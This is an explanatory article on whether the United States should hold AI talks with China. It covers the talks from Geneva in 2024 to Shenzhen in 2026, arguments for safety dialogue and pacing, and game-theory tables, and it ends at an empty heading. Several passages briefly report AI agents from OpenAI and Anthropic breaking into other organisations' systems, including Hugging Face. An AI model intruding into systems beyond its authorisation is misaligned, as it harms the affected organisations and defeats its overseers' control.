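# Should the United States and its allies hold talks with China on AI law and policy?

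## AI talks between the United States and China: terms and record

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and since 2023 their governments have talked on and off about its dangers. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the subject. The officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Talks resumed in September 2026 under President Donald Trump, when the two governments agreed to set up a standing dialogue on AI and a line to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

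People disagree about whether Washington should hold AI talks with China at all. Supporters argue that two countries competing to build the same powerful technology need some way to exchange information about its dangers. Opponents expect Beijing to use the talks to gain technology or time. The question also matters to America's allies, because some make the equipment that chip factories depend on and several hold their own talks with Beijing.

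### Kinds of talks and kinds of agreement

Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings between governments, and agreements reached there can commit the states involved. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials, who can speak more freely because they cannot commit anyone. Talks that also include serving officials are usually called Track 1.5.

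A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Extreme risks are harms that could cross borders on a very large scale, such as a biological weapon made with AI help, a major cyberattack, or humans losing control of an AI system. Government statements mostly use broader terms such as "AI risks" or "safety risks". These can also cover fraud, deepfakes or political content, so a government that promises to discuss AI risks has not said which ones it will discuss.

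In headlines, an "AI deal" can mean any of four things, which require very different commitments from governments. Exchanging information requires the least. One government tells the other how it tests a model before release, or warns it that a model has escaped its developer's control, and each still makes its own rules. Coordinating rules requires more, because the two governments align parts of their separate laws, for instance by using the same definition of a severe risk or accepting the same test for it.

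Agreeing limits means promising not to do a particular thing. The promise may be a single sentence in a summit statement, with no legal force and no inspections. Biden and Xi made such a promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty makes promises binding under international law. To ratify a treaty, an American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, while in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification.

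By December 2026, almost everything the United States and China had agreed on about AI concerned exchanging information. They had also reached two understandings on limits on AI, one about nuclear weapons in 2024 and, according to the United States, a broader one about military decisions in 2026. They had no common rules or treaty.

### The rivalry

The two governments are rivals in AI because each treats a lead in it as a source of economic and military strength that the other should not have. China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, and the Commerce Department tightened those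 restrictions again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked about it that same day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). After returning from Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the most visible American official in the 2026 talks, told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that cyberattackers were using (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reprinted from Reuters).

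### Woodside and Geneva, 2023 and 2024

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House, the leaders agreed that the risks of advanced AI needed attention and that their governments should hold talks on making it safer. China listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. Neither government named a date, an agenda or a delegation. In January 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi met in Bangkok and agreed to hold the talks that spring.

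The session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology specialists led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's lead was Yang Tao, a diplomat who handled relations with the United States as head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

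American officials told reporters before the talks that they wanted to hear how Beijing understood the risks of AI and to explain their own view. They ruled out joint research and said that export controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation wanted to object to those controls and to press its view that countries should work out how to govern AI mainly through the United Nations.

The statements that followed show how little the two lists overlapped. The White House described a candid and constructive exchange about each country's approach to AI safety and said the Americans had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China). The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, and said its delegation had stated a stern position on American restrictions and "suppression" in AI. The two sides issued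 no joint statement and left Geneva without a shared list of risks or a date for a second round.

A second round of the AI dialogue was planned but never took place. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese side listed another session, at a suitable time, among the two governments' plans. Three months later, the two presidents reached the understanding on nuclear weapons at a meeting in Lima. Biden left office in January 2025, and the change of president explains the break after that date, but not the lack of a second session in the eight months after Geneva. The dispute over chips seems to explain that earlier gap better, because chips were the subject China most wanted to raise and the United States had refused to negotiate on them. This is an inference from the two governments' statements, and the approaching American election may also have mattered.

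During Trump's first year back in office, the United States and China fought a trade war and held no session on AI. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and the Chinese account of that meeting listed AI among the fields where the two countries might cooperate. The next official exchange on AI came two years and four months after Geneva.

### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). No talks took place for four months. On 24 July, after Trump had said that he and Xi would discuss AI, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it. Spokesperson Lin Jian answered that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to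 *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (新京报, 2026). Chinese officials use "consensus" for almost anything two leaders have agreed, so it is hard to tell from the phrase what Trump and Xi had settled in May.

### Washington, September 2026

The talks eventually took place through a different part of each government. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, held the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations in the United States. The agenda included AI and tariffs. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

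The two countries had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva more than two years earlier, so some reports are wrong to call this one the first. The label goes back to a briefing on 24 September, when He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) includes the qualifier about the mechanism in its opening sentence but not in the first words of its headline, which is probably how the error spread.

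The change in who runs the talks may matter more than the number of meetings. In Geneva, the foreign ministries and White House national security staff ran the meeting, and AI was its only subject. In 2026, the Treasury and China's trade negotiators took up AI, and He Yadong said that follow-up would continue under the trade mechanism. This gave the AI talks senior sponsors who meet often, but it also put AI on the same agenda as tariff cuts and rare earths, where a dispute over one subject can hold up the others.

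Xi arrived in Washington a few days later for a three-day summit. The White House published the American terms in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are nearly identical. Each government announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

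The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026". Read strictly, a meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the weekend with Bessent and He as an exchange.

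The two governments also use different names for the new body. Washington calls it the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. AI researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Trump uses "super intelligence" to replace the term "AI", which he dislikes, so the American title does not limit the talks to such systems. Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". When asked about this on 26 September, the Foreign Ministry said that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording (赵 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*), but it did not adopt the term.

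Besides the AI terms, the leaders extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The reporter, Huizhong Wu, found no major breakthrough and described the one-page Chinese statement as light on detail. She also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make the stability between the two leaders "more durable and institutionalized".

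What the summit left undefined was most of the substance. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Chinese officials seem to have known this. One person close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary set out three subjects for that session:

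- a common way of classifying and grading AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk" and what counts as a serious loss of control;
- the scope of incident reports, the deadline for making them, the information to share, and what happens when a government fails to report;
- a wider setting for AI governance, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

This is a useful guide to what one side hoped for, though it is not an official agenda and no American document confirms it. It goes well beyond exchanging information. A shared grading of risks would coordinate rules, and penalties for failing to report would make reporting over the telephone line mandatory.

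### Shenzhen, November 2026

At the end of September, a Chinese spokesperson said that China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The next detailed American account came on 10 November, when Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, "We have begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue." The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent was describing the creation of the dialogue, which the two governments had announced in September, although the headline could suggest that a session had just opened.

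Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts when Trump and Xi met on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix reported a slightly weaker version in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), in which the Americans would make super intelligence a focus of consultations in Shenzhen and hoped to build the channel and exchange testing standards. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that two days before the leaders met, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

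Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua also reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. It did not mention a session of the AI dialogue or the incident channel, and it reported no remarks on AI other than Xi's.

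The next day, Bessent gave the American account, saying the trip's major achievements included an agreement between the presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's report includes Xi's general statement about human control but contains nothing about military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, but so far Bessent is the only source for the agreement on military decisions.

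A third version, from a news aggregator's summary, deserves less trust. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account or in Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks, and it is not attributed to a named official, so there is little reason to treat it as agreed text. BigGo Finance also reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition, which is consistent with the rest of the year's talks.

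### Did the November dialogue meet?

As of 5 December 2026, the two governments' statements do not establish that the dialogue formally met in November. The two presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's report of their meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview described a session of officials with an agenda. On 24 November, five days after the summit, the Chinese news group Caixin (财新网) published Gilad Abiri's essay on what the dialogue should take up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The caption above the essay still described the next session as set for November.

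Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, the governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation counted as the promised exchange, or the session may have been delayed. No public evidence favours one explanation over the others.

So nobody can yet say who led the dialogue. Bessent has spoken for the American side throughout, and He Lifeng led for China in September, so they are the natural guesses for the next round. Although the dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstanding, both governments have been less clear about who leads it than they were in 2024, when the names of Chhabra, Center and Yang were public.

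### Trump's public stance and his government's talks

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

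The president was denouncing international rules for AI while his Treasury secretary was negotiating about AI with America's main competitor. These positions are partly compatible. Trump objected to global regulation, but a bilateral dialogue excludes the United Nations and all other parties, and a hotline does not restrict what American companies may build. Bessent has made a similar distinction about the military understanding, saying that human involvement in major operations has "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for the lead would not affect it. On this reading, the administration will exchange information with Beijing and accept a narrow limit on armed force, but refuse anything that affects the American AI industry.

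Chinese officials who want the talks to take up the agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described will eventually conflict with President Trump's stated policy. That agenda includes common risk grades, which would affect companies as soon as either government wrote them into its own law, and a forum with more countries, which is close to what Trump turned down in Shenzhen. American officials can keep the talks going for quite a while without challenging that policy if they limit them to testing methods and alerts.

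### Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit, which the United States is hosting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Both governments agreed in September to hold the meeting. Trump told Fox News in early December that Xi would come, according to *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости that attributes the claim only to Trump.

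The known agenda for the Miami summit is trade. Reuters reported that the presidents still have to complete reciprocal tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods and decide what becomes of the truce. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open after Shenzhen. Analysts quoted the next day in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs could strain the détente. Neither Reuters' report nor РИА Новости's mentioned a session of the AI dialogue in Miami. If the officials did not meet in November, the summit is the next obvious occasion for the two governments to name a date and the people who will lead the talks.

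## The case for talking to Beijing about AI

Supporters of talks point out that an AI model can do harm far from the country where it was built. American safety rules would not stop a Chinese model from helping criminals break into American banks, and Chinese ministries would be just as helpless against a model that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco. Each government therefore has reason to care how carefully the other country's companies work.

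Supporters differ on what talks should achieve. Some want talks only about extreme risks, in which the two governments would exchange information but keep making their own decisions. Others are more ambitious and want agreed limits on frontier models or slower development.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) accepts that the two countries are racing and that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. He expects each government to reduce the risks of AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, so the most important decisions will be made within each country.

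On this view, talks can still spread good safety methods, making systems in both countries safer, and let each government see what precautions the other is taking. Sheehan cares more about competence than about agreement, because a promise to build safe systems means little when even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful.

Sheehan would decide what to share by comparing how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. If, hypothetically, a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it. He admits that learning to test for a dangerous ability is sometimes close to learning to build it. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, he would have the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

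Sheehan expects both countries to have something to offer. Americans have done more research on the safety of frontier models. Chinese regulators have four years' experience of making companies register and test their models, and have written rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks they did this without dramatically slowing innovation. He thinks Americans could learn from parts of the Chinese system, as Chinese policy experts already learn from American ideas, but he does not want the United States to copy a system that conflicts with American views on free speech and state power over companies.

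Sheehan's approach does not require either side to trust the other. Suppose a Chinese official says that his government takes the risk of AI-designed pathogens "very seriously" and tests for it. The Americans cannot take his word for it, but they can ask which tests, on which models, and what happened when a model failed. Sheehan claims that such a conversation often shows whether the other side has put real thought and effort into the problem. The Americans gain confidence in the other side's understanding of the risk, though they learn little about its intentions. Together with a sober view of Chinese interests, that confidence helps them predict what Beijing might do. Sheehan warns that without any information, leaders in each country will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win.

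### Starting with tests

Scott Singer, a colleague of Sheehan's at Carnegie, published *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* the day before the two leaders met in Beijing in May. Singer (2026) gave two reasons to retry a dialogue that had failed in Geneva. First, American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Second, Chinese researchers had begun to take extreme risks seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

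Singer would begin with dangerous-capability tests because neither country is good at them yet. Unlike a car, which stays much the same after its crash test, an AI model changes after release as its developer updates it and users discover abilities that nobody had noticed. Engineers from the two countries could compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault.

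Singer also says that neither side should tell the other how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. He wants American officials to work out these boundaries with the companies, while remembering that the companies have interests of their own.

The idea of a narrow agenda is older than the current talks. After Biden and Xi met in Woodside, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse, and urged officials to choose problems they could do something about. It would have left out both American export controls and Chinese surveillance, since either could turn the meetings into a ritual exchange of grievances. One hoped-for early success was an understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons.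 The Lima understanding of 2024 is the best evidence so far that a narrow agenda can produce a result, although it came from a summit, not the AI dialogue.

If the talks cover testing, the delegations need people who run tests. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommended bringing more scientists and technical experts into Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks. Sandia, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, has some stake in this advice because it also proposed its own Cooperative Monitoring Center as one of the organizers of such talks.

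### What Washington could learn

Some former American officials favour talks even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", as Chow reported. She wanted to know how Chinese developers were working and where they had succeeded or failed. She also wanted to understand China's vulnerabilities and how the United States might exploit them, and described this as self-preservation.

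Her argument does not depend on Chinese goodwill, because even an evasive delegation reveals something through the questions it refuses to answer and the ministries that send people. But Chinese officials can study the Americans in the same way, so the United States gains an advantage only if it learns more than it reveals.

Chu's reason for talking is also hard to combine with Sheehan's. Officials who expect the other side to look for weaknesses will say as little as possible about their failures, even though an account of a failed safeguard may be the most useful thing one safety team can give another. Washington can gather some intelligence during a serious exchange on safety, but it will probably hear less the more openly it treats the meetings as a source of intelligence.

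### Proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026, 1,224 AI workers signed a petition for regulation to "pace the frontier" of AI development and buy time to deal with new risks. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026), while Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed. The signatories worried most about automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. If a model could eventually improve itself without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, its abilities might grow faster than anyone could learn to control them. The petition did not explain how governments should control the pace.

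The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted American officials to take the idea to Beijing. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out shortly before Bessent met He Lifeng in September. Its three authors, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, argue that what safety research lacks is time, which more chips, energy or money cannot supply. They proposed five results for the September talks:

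- an "AI red phone" for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time;
- a definition, narrow at first, of the kind of "genuine security threat" that would require the two countries to slow development;
- a regular working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to control the pace, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and on keeping models under control;
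- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the danger of losing control of AI, with a commitment to discuss pacing.

The terms that the two governments announced later that month included a channel for incidents but nothing that would slow anyone down.

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which had called for the talks to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition. Conner, Murphy and Fritz saw this as an opening. They wanted the Americans to begin with a technical briefing and then take questions from the Chinese. The briefing would cover the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The three cite Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks an honest account of what Americans are seeing would be "a huge way to influence China".

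The authors' argument relies on Beijing's self-interest as much as Sheehan's does. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. They suppose that the party worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it can manage, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is plausible but largely conjecture. Their main evidence is a speech in which Xi said AI should always be under human control, but he could mean that without wanting anyone to slow down.

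They want American laboratories to publish their work on alignment and control even if Chinese laboratories publish nothing. They think this would make Americans safer, because Chinese developers could use the methods in models that people around the world download. They would limit this sharing to alignment and control, and want companies to stay on guard against Chinese attempts to obtain other American technology.

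### The argument for a deal

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Grace Werner had already made a broader case for an agreement in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025). They start from the claim that China will develop very powerful AI whatever Washington does. Progress depends mainly on skilled researchers and on scale, meaning bigger models trained with more data and computing power. China has the researchers, and they think export controls can only delay its access to computing power. The controls have also pushed Chinese companies such as DeepSeek to get more out of each chip.

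Brundage and Werner add that a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by much less than tenfold, so the United States cannot count on staying far ahead by building ever larger systems. They therefore reject the goal of a world in which only the United States has very advanced AI, a goal they attribute to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

If China will have such systems anyway, it matters how frightened its leaders are while they build them. Brundage and Werner fear that if the Communist Party came to see American AI as a threat to its rule, it might cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. They want American leaders to make clear that they do not mean to destabilise the Chinese government, and to offer to work with China on guardrails that would keep either country's systems from causing a catastrophe. They cite the Cold War, when the United States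 and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines even as they competed over nuclear weapons. Each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping its commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power.

They thought Trump might be well suited to such a deal. In his first term he had preferred bargains based on shared interests over those based on shared values, and a president who cared less about spreading a liberal international order would have fewer quarrels with Beijing. By December 2026, his agreements with Xi fell well short of the deal they had in mind.

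### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, as Xi arrived in the United States, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether estimated at 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for testing models and keeping humans in charge of them, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He also wanted incidents reported quickly through secure channels.

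Amodei proposed that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments and, after that, a global alert system (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Only the alert system resembles what Bessent was proposing to China the same week. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that Amodei wanted common standards for testing whether people could misuse a model or lose control of it.

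Both men described slowing down as their companies' own decision. Altman said OpenAI had done so before and would again. Amodei promised to "slow down as much as necessary", but added that the problem was bigger than any one company. Other statements from the two companies go further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, IT Brief UK reported. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic as wanting "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

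OpenAI and Anthropic also have money at stake. Both sell closed models, which customers can use but not download, and Roytburg points out that the testing and verification they recommend would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to afford. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports similar criticism that the rules both companies support could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that both firms seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Altman told the Council that standards should not lock in today's leading companies, but he did not have to show how a costly testing regime would avoid doing so.

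The companies' conduct gives reasons both to believe and to doubt them. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that each had released new models in the week before the speeches. Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (2025) reported that Altman told senators in May 2025 that ill-considered rules should not slow American AI down. He may well have changed his mind since. He called the Hugging Face break-in "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", and said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved.

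Some critics of the two companies also have commercial interests. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the same Council meeting that open models make everyone safer, and his company makes its business from hosting them. Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Sheehan, Singer and the three authors at the Center for American Progress work for think tanks and sell no models, so the case for talks does not come only from people who would profit from the rules.

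### Two pictures of the race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when information alone could change what governments do. Suppose each country either races or acts cautiously, by testing its models thoroughly and holding back those that fail. In each cell below, the first number is the result for the United States and the second is the result for China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better for that country.

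**Illustration: an assurance game**

| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Washington expects China to be cautious, it does better by being cautious too (a payoff of 4) than by racing (3). If it expects China to race, it does better by racing (2) than by being cautious (0). China faces the same choice, so both countries may end up cautious or both may end up racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

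Washington does not have to be certain that Beijing will be cautious. If it puts the probability of Chinese caution at *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from being cautious and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Caution is better when *p* is above two thirds. An American president who thought the chances were even would race, but good evidence that raised the estimate to three quarters would change the decision without any change in American interests.

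Evidence of caution has to be hard to fake, because a country that is racing will also claim to be cautious. Its payoff is 3 if the other country is cautious and 2 if the other races too, so it wants the other to hold back. This is why Sheehan emphasizes technical conversation. An official who says that China tests its models may be bluffing, but would find it hard to answer detailed questions about tests that nobody has run.

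In a prisoner's dilemma, being the only one to race is worth more. The next table changes only that reward, from 3 to 5.

**Illustration: a prisoner's dilemma**

| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **The US races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now the better choice for each country, whatever the other does. By racing, Washington gets 5 points instead of 4 if China is cautious, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both were cautious. Talks alone cannot change this, because even if Washington had perfect proof that China would be cautious, it would still gain a point by racing.

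An agreement can help if it penalizes cheating. Suppose a country gains 1 point by racing against a cautious partner but loses 3 points if the partner catches it. Racing then leaves it worse off on average when the chance of getting caught is above one third, because the expected loss is more than the point gained. This is why the ambitious proposals need verification.

Fear of retaliation can also restrain both sides if they face the same choice every year. It restrains them less if one win could settle the contest, as it might if the first self-improving system gave its owner a lasting lead. So the danger that makes Conner, Murphy and Fritz want a slower pace also makes the race harder to stop. It weakens Brundage and Werner's case for restraint too, because a lead of a few months could then be very valuable even if China was certain to catch up later.

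American officials have described the race in ways that fit both tables. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. Taken literally, his reasoning fits the assurance game, because Chinese restraint would remove his objection. The Center for American Progress considered that hopeful reading but also said Washington might refuse to pause regardless. Trump supported the gloomier view when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. If he values the lead for its own sake, he has little reason to slow down because China does.

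Whether caution makes sense for a country acting alone probably depends on what the caution involves. Thorough testing before release may delay a company by some weeks, but it protects the company's own country first, so it can be worth doing whatever the other country does. Sheehan's argument relies on measures like this. A country that stopped work on the most advanced models for a year could lose its lead, which is much closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Talks are therefore more likely to improve testing than to slow development.

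### Skill or time

Both versions of the case rest on self-interest, and neither Carnegie author wants to trade chips for safety promises. Conner, Murphy and Fritz likewise don't want complaints about export controls to take over the talks. The main disagreement is over what developers in both countries need to make AI safer. Sheehan thinks they need more skill, and that getting their governments to agree to do the same things matters much less. Conner, Murphy and Fritz think developers need more time.

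Which side is right depends partly on how fast AI improves. If dangerous abilities appear gradually, better tests in both countries may be enough, and demanding binding limits could spoil a useful exchange by setting goals it cannot reach. If AI systems soon begin to improve themselves, tests may reveal dangers faster than anyone can fix them. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly, which would be hard if they had never discussed how to slow down.

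The two camps could have agreed on much of the agenda for 2026. Both would accept a phone line and a narrow definition of a serious threat. They disagree about whether American officials should bring up the pace of AI development at all, and about how much research to share. Singer would limit what each side tells the other about its tests, while the Center for American Progress would publish alignment research for the whole world.

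### The weakest premises

The modest version depends on participants who know what happens inside the laboratories and can act on what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments still lack institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models, and that this gap is the main reason the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president. The 2026 talks began under Treasury officials and trade negotiators. If a trade negotiator cannot explain how Chinese companies test for loss of control, the Americans still cannot tell whether the companies run good tests. Bringing engineers, as Sandia suggests, would solve part of the problem, but it would not give either government the authority it lacks.

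People who understand a risk may also fail to control it. OpenAI and Anthropic employ some of the people who know most about loss of control, yet in July both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Chinese officials could convince the Americans that they understood the danger and still preside over a similar failure. Drexel's objection in *Promethean Rivalry*, published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, is more basic. He considers China's AI safety culture more dangerous than America's, and thinks that Washington's diplomatic focus on catastrophic risks gives ground to it.

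The ambitious version's most doubtful assumption is that both governments would choose to slow the race if each could be sure the other would too. There is little public evidence that either would. According to Roytburg, Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi has spoken about human control and cooperation, but neither idea commits him to slower development.

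A slowdown would also affect the two countries differently. If it applied only to the most advanced developers, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up, and Washington would have little reason to agree. Extending it to companies further behind would preserve the American lead, which would give Beijing little reason to sign. The Center for American Progress leaves the design of any pacing mechanism to the working group it proposes, which would have to find terms that both governments preferred to the race.

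## The case against: talks as naive or harmful

Most American critics object to particular forms of engagement, such as an agreement that would hold back American AI, a summit staged for Chinese television, or serious bargaining before the United States has a bigger lead. Hardly any want the two governments to stop speaking altogether.

### Who the opponents are

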